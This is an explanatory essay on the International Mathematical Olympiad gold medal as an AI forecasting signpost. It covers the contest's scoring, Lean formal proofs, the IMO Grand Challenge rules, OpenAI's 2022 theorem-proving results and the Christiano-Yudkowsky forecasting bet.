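# The International Mathematical Olympiad gold medal as an AI forecasting signpost, 2019 to 2026

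## The contest, its scoring, and what it means to name a signpost in advance

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics contest for secondary-school students from more than a hundred countries. AI researchers have also used it to measure AI systems since 2019, when a group of them set the challenge of building an AI that could win a gold medal. In 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk, publicly gave their probabilities that an AI would do so by the end of 2025. Several AI systems reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

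Forecasters cared about an AI winning IMO gold because they disagreed about how fast AI was progressing. They wanted a signpost, meaning an event they could name years ahead that would help settle the disagreement by happening or not happening. How much IMO gold could settle depends on what a gold score takes, which changes from year to year.

### How the contest works

Each country sends up to six students, who compete as individuals. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), they sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Contestants earn points for their proofs. A correct numerical answer without a proof earns at most one point, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

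The marking is more elaborate than in most exams. The Jury, made up of the national team leaders and a chair, picks the problems from a confidential shortlist and approves a marking scheme for each one before any student sees the problems. After the exam, each leader reads their own students' scripts. Official graders called coordinators read the same scripts independently, and then two of them meet the leader to agree on a mark. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to a Jury vote.

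Evan Chen, a coach of the US team who blogs as vEnhance, coordinated one problem in 2024 and another in 2025. In *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), he says the meetings were much friendlier than the joke that casts leaders as defence attorneys and coordinators as prosecutors. His 2024 team spent most of a day on the first draft of its marking scheme. Nearly all the partial credit depended on two one-point items, and most scripts got 0, 1 or 7. The 2025 scheme was so strict that he several times had to call over the problem captain to confirm it to a leader. An outside mathematician without the scheme can judge whether a proof is correct, but can only guess how many points an incomplete one would have earned. The 2025 post *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* adds that coordinators also talk to one another to keep their marks consistent, which a lone grader cannot do.

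The Jury decides the medals last. It may give them to no more than half the contestants unless two thirds of its members agree to go higher, and the numbers of gold, silver and bronze must be in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to about one contestant in twelve. Nobody knows the gold cutoff beforehand, because it is whatever score comes closest to producing these proportions. The IMO's *Results* give a gold cutoff of 24 points in 2021, 34 in 2022, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. In 1987, gold required a perfect 42. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) put the latest cutoff at 29.

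The Jury has some discretion over medal boundaries, and Joseph Myers (2026) describes how it exercises that discretion in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*. Since 2015, members have voted using charts of how many medals of each colour a boundary would produce, without seeing the underlying scores, so that leaders are less tempted to vote for their own students. Ties limit the options. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* lists a 2025 contestant with 35 points in 27th place, and 46 contestants shared that score, so the Jury could award 26 golds or 72, but no number in between. It chose 72, among 630 contestants. The New Zealand Mathematical Olympiad Committee's *2025 IMO Results* list a student who took silver with 29 points, a score that earned gold in 2024 and 2026.

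An AI system can earn a gold-level score, meaning that its answers would have scored at or above that year's gold cutoff for human contestants. It cannot win any of these medals, because contestants must be school students and may not bring computers into the room.

### Difficulty and the moving cutoff

By custom, each day has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in that order. Epoch AI judges that Problems 1 and 4 might be routine for a competent mathematics undergraduate, while Problems 3 and 6 are sometimes very difficult even for professionals.

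*Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) explains Chen's finer measure, which rates problems in steps of five from 0 to about 50. A 5 is the easiest problem suitable for an IMO, a 25 fits well in the middle slot of a paper, and a 40 is too hard for that slot. Only a handful of students usually solve a 45, and Chen calls a 50 "brutal". He rates problems for a well-trained student and counts fiddly detail as difficulty, so a long routine calculation can get a high rating.

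The table below shows his ratings beside the gold cutoffs. The 2025 ratings come from Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). The last column is calculated by adding up the problems' points in order of rating, easiest first, until the total reaches the cutoff.

| Year | Gold cutoff | MOHS ratings, Problems 1 to 6 | Easiest route to gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 15, 45, 45, 15, 20, 35 | three problems up to 20, plus 3 points on the 35 |
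| 2022 | 34 | 10, 15, 40, 10, 20, 40 | four problems up to 20, plus 6 points on a 40 |
| 2023 | 32 | 5, 25, 30, 10, 35, 45 | four problems up to 30, plus 4 points on the 35 |
| 2024 | 29 | 5, 25, 45, 10, 35, 40 | four problems up to 35, plus 1 point on the 40 |
| 2025 | 35 | 5, 20, 25, 15, 15, 50 | five problems up to 25 |

The highest cutoff in the table goes with the least demanding route. This is expected, because when five problems are within reach, many students solve all five, which raises the cutoff. A system that solves every problem rated up to 25 and scores nothing on harder ones would have reached gold in 2025 but, with the same ability, only bronze in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2024 it would have scored 21, one point short of silver.

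These ratings are one man's opinion, as Chen himself acknowledges. In 2017, for example, he rated Problems 2 and 3 both at 40, although contestants averaged 2.3 points on Problem 2 and 0.04 on Problem 3. He attributes the gap to a generous marking scheme for Problem 2 and to the time that problem took away from Problem 3. In a 2024 blog post, *MOHS was a mistake*, he regretted the endless arguments the scale had started and told stronger students to stop using it. Epoch AI still uses it because nothing else comes as close to an authoritative opinion, which seems fair as long as nobody treats a five-point difference as meaningful.

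More fundamentally, both the ratings and the cutoff measure what is hard for people. Language models can turn a geometry problem into coordinates and work through pages of algebra that a student would rarely have time for. They have also been trained on far more text than a student could read, so they may be able to use a trick from an obscure journal article that the organisers assumed no contestant would know. Problems that are easy for people can also be hard for models. None of the publicly available models that the evaluation project MathArena tested solved Problem 1 of 2025, the easiest of the six for humans. Epoch AI had called medals "a fickle metric" before the 2025 contest.

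### Two ways to write a proof

IMO contestants write natural-language proofs, which are proofs in ordinary mathematical prose for a human to judge. For example, to prove that the product ab of two whole numbers is even whenever b is even, a contestant might write, "Suppose b is even, so b = k + k for some whole number k. Then ab = a(k + k) = ak + ak, which is a whole number added to itself, so ab is even."

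A formal proof makes the same argument in a computer language strict enough for a program to check every step. Most formal olympiad work uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Here is the claim again in Lean, adapted from an example in the *Introduction* to the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*:

```
example (a b : ℕ) (h : Even b) : Even (a * b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
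  use a * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The first line states the theorem. It introduces two natural numbers, a and b, and an assumption, h, that b is even; the claim to prove follows the last single colon. The second line unpacks h into a number k and the fact, hk, that b = k + k. The third line gives a * k as the number that, added to itself, equals ab. The fourth replaces b with k + k, and the last does the algebra.

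Commands like these are tactics, which Lean's documentation describes as instructions for building a proof term, the complete proof in Lean's own notation. A small core program, the kernel, checks the finished term. The rest of the software runs to tens of thousands of lines and may well contain bugs, but *Introduction to Lean*, a 2026 lecture, explains that those bugs can't make a false proof pass because the kernel checks the result. Authors rarely start from nothing, since a proof can cite any theorem in Lean's shared library, Mathlib, which held about 283,000 in 2026.

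Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the problem on the exam paper. Somebody has to translate the problem into Lean, and the translation can make the task easier or harder. Many IMO problems ask contestants to determine a value, as all five non-geometry problems did in 2025, and a Lean statement that already includes the value reveals part of the solution. Myers (2025) posted his own Lean versions of that year's problems in *IMO 2025 problem statements* in July 2025. He warned that AI developers who reported formal-to-formal results, where the system receives the problem in Lean and returns a Lean proof, would deserve criticism if they did not all work from a common version.

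Lean also either accepts a proof or rejects it, with no partial credit such as three points out of seven. A prose proof can earn partial credit, but its score then depends on who grades it and which marking scheme they use.

### Signposts and odds

In forecasting, a signpost is an observable event that someone names in advance as evidence about how fast AI is progressing. Naming it in advance matters most because, once a machine has passed a milestone, people can easily feel that it was always coming or never meant much, and nobody can check what they would have said a year earlier. Medical researchers had the same problem with clinical trials, and many now publish a trial's design before they collect the data. They call this pre-registration, a term that also fits naming a signpost in advance.

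To pre-register a signpost, a forecaster needs an event, such as an AI reaching a gold-level score, and criteria precise enough that two people who disagree about everything else would agree on whether it had happened. The criteria need to specify whether the system may receive the problems in Lean, how long it may run, and who marks the proofs. The forecaster also needs to give a probability and a deadline, since a prediction that AI will get there eventually can never be proven wrong. Finally, the forecaster needs to state beforehand how each outcome would change their mind, which is the easiest part to leave out.

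Epoch AI's preview of the 2025 contest met nearly all the requirements for naming a signpost in advance. It gave AlphaProof, a Google system that writes proofs in Lean, a 70% chance of gold, and added that such a gold might show nothing new. It gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either find a qualitatively creative solution or solve Problem 3 or 6. Language models then solved Problem 3, so the event forecast at 5% had technically occurred. But the forecast had used the problem's number as a proxy for its difficulty, and that year's Problem 3 was easier than its number suggested, at 25 on Chen's scale. Epoch AI concluded afterwards that it had learned little.

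Bayes' rule gives the size of an update, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Suppose someone is weighing two hypotheses, that AI progress is fast and that it is slow. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, Ana thinks slow progress is three times as likely as fast progress, so her odds on fast progress are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. She gives an AI a 60% chance of reaching gold by the deadline if progress is fast and a 15% chance if it is slow. If an AI reaches gold in time, the likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, so her odds become 4 to 3 and her probability of fast progress rises to about 57%. If none does, the ratio is 40/85, or about 0.47, and her probability falls from 25%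 to about 14%.

Her update depends on the ratio of her two conditional probabilities, not on how surprised she feels. Suppose an AI wins gold in a year when five of the six problems are easy, and she thinks the chance of that in such a year is 65% if progress is fast and 50% if it is slow. The ratio is now 1.3, and she moves from 25% to 30%. The headline would be the same in both cases. She should therefore account for the difficulty of each year's problems. She should also write her numbers down before the result is known, because afterward she could very easily convince herself that she had thought 50% all along.

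The same arithmetic can score forecasters against each other. A forecaster who gives an unlikely event a higher probability than a rival does will gain a lot on the rival if it happens and lose little if it doesn't. Suppose Ben had given the event 40% and Carla 10%. If it happened, Ben's weight relative to Carla's would be multiplied by four. Each doubling counts as one bit of epistemic credit, so Ben would gain two bits. If it didn't happen, Carla would gain on Ben by a ratio of only 90/60, or about 0.6 of a bit.

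Forecasters had good reasons to settle on the IMO. The regulations call for new problems that no other competition has used, which greatly reduces the risk of contamination, where a model's training data already contains the test questions or their solutions. The date is public months ahead. Experts with no stake in any AI company write the marking schemes, and several hundred of the world's most talented teenagers provide a comparison that newspaper readers can understand. Chen, however, thinks medal comparisons between humans and computers are more distracting than helpful, and that people who can follow the mathematics would do better to read the problems and solutions.

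Outside judges were also not readily available for an AI. The IMO's coordinators mark the scripts of human contestants, and its regulations have no clause on machine entrants. Anyone who wanted to hold an AI to the standard of an IMO gold therefore had to write their own rules.

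## 2019 to 2021: the IMO Grand Challenge and its rules

The first people to write such rules worked with Lean, which Leonardo de Moura, a researcher at Microsoft, had launched in 2013. On 7 September 2019 he posted links on the Lean community's forum to a project whose one aim was to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the IMO (de Moura 2019, *IMO Grand Challenge*). His colleague Daniel Selsam, a founder of the project, did most of the explaining. When a forum member asked about a reward, de Moura offered glory, "AI legend status" and a seven-digit salary.

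*The IMO Grand Challenge* (Selsam, 2020), a set of slides, lists a committee of de Moura and five others: Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, Reid Barton of the University of Pittsburgh, Percy Liang of Stanford, Sarah Loos of Apple and Freek Wiedijk of the University of Nijmegen. Buzzard had won IMO gold in 1987, when gold required a perfect score. In Patrick Massot's forum thread *Team* (2019), Selsam described the committee's members as people who thought the challenge worthwhile and would help with rules and tools. They were not a team of competitors, and he hoped that many teams would compete.

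Selsam wanted a target that would guide research for years, as chess had done before the computer Deep Blue. His slides give several reasons for choosing the IMO. The problems are precise, a machine can check the solutions, and solvers need little background knowledge. Yet people agreed that the contest was extremely hard, perhaps "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. The contest also has new problems every year, a gold medal is a clear measure of success, and the organisers thought they had a real chance of winning one.

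These reasons are in tension if the IMO is meant to be a signpost. Specialised search does well in a small, closed world with machine-checkable answers, and a win by specialised search would be weak evidence about AI in general. Buzzard laughed when someone raised the idea at a conference in April 2019, because he thought computers were "a million miles from this". By September he thought a program might solve the occasional problem, since he and others had found some IMO solutions straightforward to formalise.

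### The proposed rules

On their project page, IMO Grand Challenge, the organisers called the rules a preliminary proposal. The central rule was the formal-to-formal (F2F) format, in which problems and proofs are both written in Lean. In Johan Commelin's forum thread *F2F* (2019), Selsam explained that he wanted people to agree on the scoring before the test, and feared that with human judges it would be hard to prevent controversy afterwards.

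He also worried that a program might reach gold by running some standard algorithm and printing proofs that nobody could follow, which he would have considered a quirk of the test more than progress in AI. The ten-minute rule partly addressed this by limiting how long and low-level a proof could be. The Lean kernel had to be able to check each proof in ten minutes, roughly the time a human judge spends on a solution. A team using Sturm sequences, a method for counting the real roots of a polynomial, would have to include formal proofs of every fact it relied on, and the kernel would have to check those within the same ten minutes.

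This raised the question of which facts a proof could assume. Selsam first planned a special library containing only facts that contestants may cite without proof or that are too obvious to mention. Scott Morrison, a Mathlib contributor, thought this was a lot of work for little gain, because most of Mathlib is irrelevant to the IMO. Within two weeks Selsam had dropped the idea of banning parts of Mathlib.

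The AI gets no partial credit, which makes gold harder to reach. Its total score has to be a multiple of seven, so to meet the gold cutoff it would have needed four complete solutions in 2021 and five in each year from 2022 to 2025. In 2024, an AI with four solutions would have scored 28 and missed gold by one point, which a student could have earned through partial credit on another problem.

The AI has the same four and a half hours for each paper as a student, but it may use any amount of computing power. The time limit keeps the comparison with students recognisable, but it constrains the AI much less because a laboratory can run thousands of searches in parallel. The organisers were relying on this kind of search. In Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (September 2020), Buzzard suggested that a computer might find the brilliant idea by generating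 thousands of candidates and rejecting them until it came across the right one.

Under the last conditions, the AI cannot query the internet, so it can't look up a solution. It must also be open source, easy to reproduce, and public before the first day of the IMO. The early release shows that nobody has adjusted the system to the new problems, and the open code lets other researchers learn from the winner. In slides from 2020, Selsam frames the first aim as a checksum, a short code computed from the system's files that changes if anybody edits them.

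By May 2021 Selsam doubted that the open-source condition was feasible. In Rute's forum thread *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge* (2021), he wrote that the winner might depend on an organisation's billion-dollar model, in which case the rule would have to change. If outsiders couldn't run a system, the organisers might have to rely on an honour code. Yudkowsky later complained about the condition too.

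The rules also did not require teams to announce their entry beforehand, so a laboratory could test its system privately and stay silent if it failed. In January 2023, Myers argued in Kevin Lacker's forum thread *Current status?* (2020) that entrants should therefore have to declare themselves publicly in advance. He also wanted independent agreement, before the contest, that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

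### A contest without human judges

The project page originally described the formal format as a way to eliminate "the need for human judges". Forum members objected within hours. Commelin asked, half-jokingly, how judges could then say why they should trust Lean's solution or why it deserved a gold medal. Massot warned that IMO judges would dislike the phrase, because some mathematicians already felt threatened by formal mathematics. Jason Rute, another forum member, thought the wording confused the organisers' proposal, a separate contest for computers like computer chess, with a new way to judge the existing contest. Selsam promised to clarify, and the page later gave the purpose as removing ambiguity about the scoring rules.

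Rute's description seems right, and the separate contest tests somewhat different skills. The AI never has to read a problem in prose, which makes its job easier, but it has to spell out details that a student can skip. Marić and Stojanović-Đurđević (2020) show how much detail this can require in *Formalizing IMO Problems and Solutions in Isabelle/HOL*, which uses Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. One of their examples is a 2006 problem about a sequence of numbers, where the official solution is simply labelled a proof by induction. To formalise it, they had to work out which kind of induction the argument needed and prove a separate lemma just to split the first term off a sum.

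Another of their examples, from 2017, involves a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles. A student can understand the setup from a sketch, and the informal solution is very short, but even the statement was hard to formalise. Formalising it meant encoding each rectangle as four numbers, converting it to a set of unit squares, and defining "overlap" and "cover" before stating what a valid cutting is.

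### Problems that ask for an answer

The harder objection concerned problems that ask contestants to "determine" something. Problem 1 of 2019 concerns functions f that take an integer and return an integer. Contestants must find every such f for which this equation holds, whichever integers a and b stand for:

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b))

A student could start by setting a = 0, which gives f(f(b)) = f(0) + 2f(b) for every b. Using this with a + b in place of b turns the original equation into

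f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(0) + 2f(a + b)

Setting b = 0 here gives f(2a) = 2f(a) − f(0). Substituting that back and dividing by 2 gives f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) − f(0). With a = 1, this means that f changes by f(1) − f(0) each time its input increases by 1, so f(x) = mx + c for some integers m and c. Putting mx + c into the original equation shows that either m = 0 and c = 0, or m = 2 and c can be any integer. The solutions are therefore f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 2x + c for every integer c.

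The student has found an answer and proved it correct. The obvious way to request both in Lean is to ask for a set S of functions, with a proof that a function belongs to S exactly when it satisfies the equation. In a design note, Selsam, writing as dselsam, in *Determine*, showed that this request has a worthless solution. Here is a simplified version:

```
def Good (f : ℤ → ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ a b : ℤ, f (2*a) + 2 * f b = f (f (a+b))

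example : ∃ S : Set (ℤ → ℤ), ∀ f, f ∈ S ↔ Good f :=
  ⟨{f | Good f}, fun _ => Iff.rfl⟩
```

The first two lines define a function as "good" if it satisfies the equation. The next line states that some set S contains exactly the good functions. The last line takes S to be "the set of good functions" and proves the statement from the fact that a function is good if and only if it is good. Lean accepts this because it is true, but a coordinator would give it no points. Commelin remarked that students in Germany try the same trick in exams, and had heard of some threatening to sue when they lost marks for it.

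Selsam tried to rule out such answers by requiring a set with a program that decides whether any given function belongs to it. That fails on this problem, since no program can check in general whether two functions agree at all of the infinitely many integers. He then tried requiring the answer as a list, either finite or numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But some problems have answers that nobody can list, such as all real numbers between 0 and 1.

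Floris van Doorn, another Lean user, pointed out that a program could give a finite list as its answer and still not solve the problem. His example, in Rute's forum thread *How to help?* (2019), was Problem 4 of 2019, which asks for certain pairs of whole numbers. Suppose a program proves that both numbers in any solution are below 10^(10^100). It can then define its answer as the finite list of all solutions below that bound, without finding any of them. A human grader would reject this because finding them by checking every pair would take a finite but impossible amount of work.

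Van Doorn suggested putting the answer in the Lean statement and asking only for a proof, saying that finding the answer was not the hard part. Massot replied that even this easy problem becomes much easier once the solver has the answer, and van Doorn conceded the point. In the solution above, for instance, a solver who has 2x + c knows to look for a proof that f is a straight line. Selsam insisted that finding the answer had to remain part of the challenge.

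Another idea was to accept only answers built from an approved list of operations, constants and functions. Buzzard suggested that a problem asking for a number is really asking for a sequence of calculator buttons that produces it, and Chris Hughes wrote a Lean version that allowed arithmetic, square roots, π and a few standard functions. Selsam feared that a complete list would be complicated and still be too strict, too lenient or both.

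He settled on having people inspect the answers but not the proofs. This looks like a sensible compromise, since people rarely disagree about whether an answer is genuine. But it brings back human judges, who in 2025 would have had to inspect the answers to five of the six problems. Commelin said in September 2020 that the forum's discussions had still not resolved the issue satisfactorily.

### What Lean could do

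The software was also far from ready. Selsam was building on Lean 4, a new version that had no tactics in September 2019, while Mathlib was written for Lean 3. In *Is this happening in 2020?*, Rute (2020) asked which version the contest would use and what form the problems would take, but nobody in the thread could tell him. By September 2020 Mathlib covered most of what a mathematics student learns in two years of university, but it lacked some elementary material that the IMO requires. De Moura told Quanta Magazine that "we'd probably get a zero" if Lean entered that year's contest.

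Lean's worst gap was in geometry. Myers (2020), in *IMO 2019 shortlist*, judged that Mathlib could already express most of the shortlisted problems outside geometry, but that most of the geometry problems needed new definitions. In May 2021 Selsam still described Lean as a long way from being able to state geometry problems. The IMO nearly always includes at least one geometry problem, so in a year when gold required five complete solutions, an AI that couldn't be given that problem would have had to solve all the others.

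Selsam planned for mathematicians to formalise old IMO solutions, from which his team would extract general strategies, such as trying small cases or looking for symmetry. The team would write these as tactics with some choices left open, train neural networks to make the choices, and leave the rest to brute search. In *Building geometry solvers for the IMO Grand Challenge*, Jesse Michael Han (2020) describes a summer spent with Selsam on the geometry part. Their first solver worked backwards from the goal, and the search quickly grew too large. For example, the solver could use other points to prove that four points lie on one circle, but the simplest version of that step opened a new branch for every choice of three points in the diagram. With ten points that makes 120 branches, each of which can split again. Han and Selsam then had the program draw the diagram and ignore subgoals that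 were obviously false in it. Han reckoned that even a superhuman geometry solver would be only a quarter of what the challenge needed.

No entry appeared in 2021. In Myers's thread *IMO 2021* (2021), Selsam wrote "Not this year", because the team had been busy with Lean 4 and moving Mathlib to it. Morrison had said in May that any system that convincingly scored 1 point out of 42 would be extremely impressive, although the lowest score above zero under the challenge's rules was 7.

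By May 2021 the organisers were treating the rules more loosely than the project page suggested. Rute proposed that month that the challenge was essentially about whether a computer could get IMO gold and what that would take, and Selsam agreed. Selsam also predicted that the committee would accept a win entirely in natural language, without Lean. This is awkward for a signpost, because forecasters now had a written rule and an organiser's remark that conflicted.

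Selsam had not planned for a win in natural language because he thought it very unlikely. According to Rute, he had once said he would resign if it happened. In January 2023, before any AI had won in either format, Selsam said he had resigned to take a new job. He also called formal proof "the underdog", because it needed a lot of human labour while language models kept improving as they grew.

### OpenAI's results of February 2022

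Rute (2019) noted in *Inequalities* that a program for solving olympiad inequalities was the hardest item on OpenAI's public list of research requests. On 2 February 2022, OpenAI announced in *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* that a language model had proved a range of competition problems in Lean, and said it hoped this would encourage work on the Grand Challenge.

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The model takes the current state of a Lean proof and generates tactics, which Lean then tries. It also estimates how much of the proof remains, and the search concentrates on the branches where that estimate is lowest. The researchers add every completed proof to the training data, then retrain the model and run it on the same problems again. The retrained model can usually solve a few more.

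Chess programs can improve by playing against themselves, since an equally strong opponent always provides a suitable challenge. A theorem prover has no opponent, and it learns little from theorems far beyond its ability, so Polu and colleagues gave theirs statements of varied difficulty. About 25,000 came from Mathlib, and the model had already trained on human proofs of those. The rest, which came without proofs, were 5,600 computer-generated inequalities and 327 problems, mostly from textbooks, that the researchers formalised by hand. The benefit of retraining was clearest on the inequalities. The retrained model eventually proved six of the 800 in the hardest group, while a model that only made more attempts, without retraining, proved none.

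OpenAI reported a headline score of 41.2% on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal competition problems, against a previous best of 29.3%. Those figures are for the half of the benchmark meant for development, with eight attempts per problem. On the half reserved for final testing, the score rose from 29.2% to 34.5%. Only part of the headline gain came from the repeated rounds of retraining. The model already scored 35.5% before they began, helped by a larger search and other changes.

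The model solved 26 problems from the AMC 12 and six from the AIME, two American school contests, but only two adapted from the IMO. Those two dated from 1961 and 1964, and one was a much weaker version of the original. Selsam had asked researchers the previous May not to claim too much until a system did well on a new IMO. Polu and colleagues thought the main obstacle was that the model could not combine more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning, and OpenAI described the model as "still very far" from the best students.

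## November 2021 to February 2022: the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

By November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had been arguing over how suddenly AI would transform the world. They had spent hours trying and failing to find an event in the next few years that one of them thought much more likely than the other did. To find such a disagreement, they put probabilities on the Grand Challenge, which had rules but no entrants.

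### Two theories, one near future

Christiano expected a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. (Doubling currently takes about 25 years.) He reasoned that before anyone built an extremely powerful AI, somebody would build a slightly worse one that was already worth a lot of money. He expected heavy investment to then keep the steps from one system to the next small.

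Yudkowsky expected a fast or "hard" takeoff, in which the economy looks ordinary until some system crosses a threshold, and then nobody has time to respond. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 others on average but keeps growing if that number rises slightly to 1.001.

The blogger Scott Alexander explained in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) why the disagreement was hard to bet on in practice. The worlds that Christiano and Yudkowsky predicted would look the same until the takeoff, which Yudkowsky thought would probably kill everyone.

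In an online chat on 14 September 2021, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised people like him, without naming the events beforehand. They discussed some possible bets. Christiano expected the income from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to grow smoothly. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, so it was hard to find a number to bet on. A bet on whether AI would cause a year of 10% economic growth didn't suit Yudkowsky either, because Christiano would win if it happened and Yudkowsky could only collect once the world was ending.

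The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript on 22 November (MIRI, 2021), and he and Christiano kept looking for a bet in the comments. Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology. They discussed machine translation and romantic chatbots but still had no bet.

When theorem proving came up in passing, Christiano called it a possible bellwether, because researchers can use it to test large models without spending billions of dollars. Yudkowsky replied that he might be the more optimistic of the two about impressive demonstrations, though not about profits, and asked what Christiano thought a theorem prover could not do within five years. Christiano named the IMO Grand Challenge. His median guess was that in five years automated provers would solve 10% of the problems on the IMO's shortlists, excluding geometry and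 three-variable inequalities.

### From 1% to 8%

Yudkowsky said he would not be at all surprised by a run of startling theorem-proving results in 2023, followed by an IMO win in 2024. Christiano put a win in 2024 at around 1%. Another commenter then suggested a bet, noting that forecasters on Metaculus gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning the challenge by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky answered that his probability was "at least 16%".

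Yudkowsky reached 16% by doubling the Metaculus figure. He said he would have to look into the subject before naming a higher number, and he never named one. The 16% was a real commitment, but it did not come from an analysis of what theorem provers could do.

Christiano raised his figure to perhaps 2% for the next three years, and to under 4% by the end of 2025. Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, suggested that he specify gold, since he would find a bronze much less impressive. Until then, Christiano had relied on his memories of the 2008 IMO, which he had attended.

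He then read the IMO papers from 2011 to 2020, looked up the gold cutoffs, and considered how a very impressive automated prover would have done. He thought gold was probably out of reach in 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2020. It looked tough but possible in 2012, 2017, 2018 and 2019, and possible in 2011 and 2015. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions are enough for gold. In 2011, for example, the prover could have skipped two problems, and he thought both of the hard ones might be solvable by brute force anyway.

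Even an easy paper would help only if somebody had made a serious and mostly successful effort to build the prover. But a team with a promising system could try again every year until it got a paper that suited it. Christiano wrote that he felt bad about his 4% estimate and deserved to lose some points for it. He settled on 8% for gold.

In a later comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano called his early numbers a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks are in one's own field. He had revised them within a week, without seeing any progress in AI, so he thought the revision had little to do with AI forecasting. But if he had stayed at 4%, a gold would have earned Yudkowsky two bits of credit instead of one.

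Yudkowsky also questioned whether anyone can rule out an achievement four years ahead. He argued that sceptics who say something will not happen in the next five or ten years are right in most years, because it can first happen in only one of them, but that they are often still saying so two years before it happens. He thought people could rule something out only about two years ahead, except in the most obvious cases.

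Christiano replied that his horizon depended on how long and robust a trend he could extrapolate. He had almost no trend to work from in theorem proving. Little money had gone into the field, so a laboratory could scale up computing power by several orders of magnitude and would probably find plenty of easy improvements. He expected to become less confident as systems got closer to the challenge.

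This is a fair answer, but it shows that neither man had much evidence for his number. Both were guessing how money and attention would change a field that had so far been neglected.

### What had to happen

OpenAI's theorem-proving results of February 2022 prompted Christiano to restate both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and he gave Yudkowsky a few weeks to change his. They were forecasting whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the Grand Challenge. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. They staked credibility but no money.

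Christiano and Yudkowsky ignored the Grand Challenge's open-source rule because neither cared about it. They were less careful about the deadline. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave a probability of more than 16% that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, and suggested testing for it on past IMO problems kept out of the AI's training data. An AI that first reached gold level on past problems in November 2025 would have satisfied his wording but not Christiano's. Christiano did not address the difference in detail until 2025.

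Alexander gave a third version in his summary, describing the bet as about a win "before 2025". That wording leaves out the 2025 contest, the last of the four eligible, where AI systems reached the gold score.

Christiano thought a silver or bronze medal was much more likely than gold, perhaps 20%, though he had barely considered the number. He would not change his views if an AI won one, and Yudkowsky would get no credit unless he made a separate prediction about the lower medals.

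### The hardest-problem prediction

Christiano also put the probability that an AI would be able to solve the single hardest problem at any of the four contests at under 4%. This forecast was closer to what he believed. Students who can solve the hardest problems usually win gold, but a machine might win gold on a lucky set of problems without being able to solve the hardest ones. He was most confident in it for ad hoc problems, which don't fit a standard method.

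Christiano would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing each paper, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. Problem 6 normally counts as the hardest. Problem 3 counts instead if Problem 6 is geometry, or if Problem 3 is combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and Problem 6 is algebra. These exceptions are meant to avoid problems that a program might solve by calculation.

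For the four eligible contests, the procedure selects Problem 6 in 2022 (rated 40 on Evan Chen's difficulty scale), Problem 3 in 2023 (30) and 2024 (45), and Problem 6 in 2025 (50). Chen rates Problems 5 and 6 of 2023 higher than Problem 3, at 35 and 45, so an AI could have solved that year's "hardest problem" without being able to solve either of them.

The exception for combinatorics affected the outcome in 2024. Google's AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* counts as hard. But Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's procedure selected Problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve. Epoch AI pointed out that the systems that reached the gold score in 2025 did not solve that year's hardest problem either. So Christiano's prediction held in all four contests, but he earned no credit against Yudkowsky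 for it because Yudkowsky never gave a number of his own.

### What Christiano promised to conclude from a gold

Christiano also said in advance how a gold would change his mind. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution, from 25% to about 40%. He would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%, because a gold would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and on what people chose to work on than on a slow, smooth increase in scale. He would also take it as a sign that his error bars were too narrow, which would support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

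Yudkowsky would receive one bit of epistemic credit, because he had given gold twice Christiano's probability. As logarithms to base 2, the credit for each result is:

If an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

If none does: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bit to Christiano

Christiano's updates on TAI and takeoff need a separate calculation because they concern his own beliefs, not his standing against Yudkowsky. A gold would move his odds of TAI by 2040 from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2, and his odds of a hard takeoff from 3:7 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

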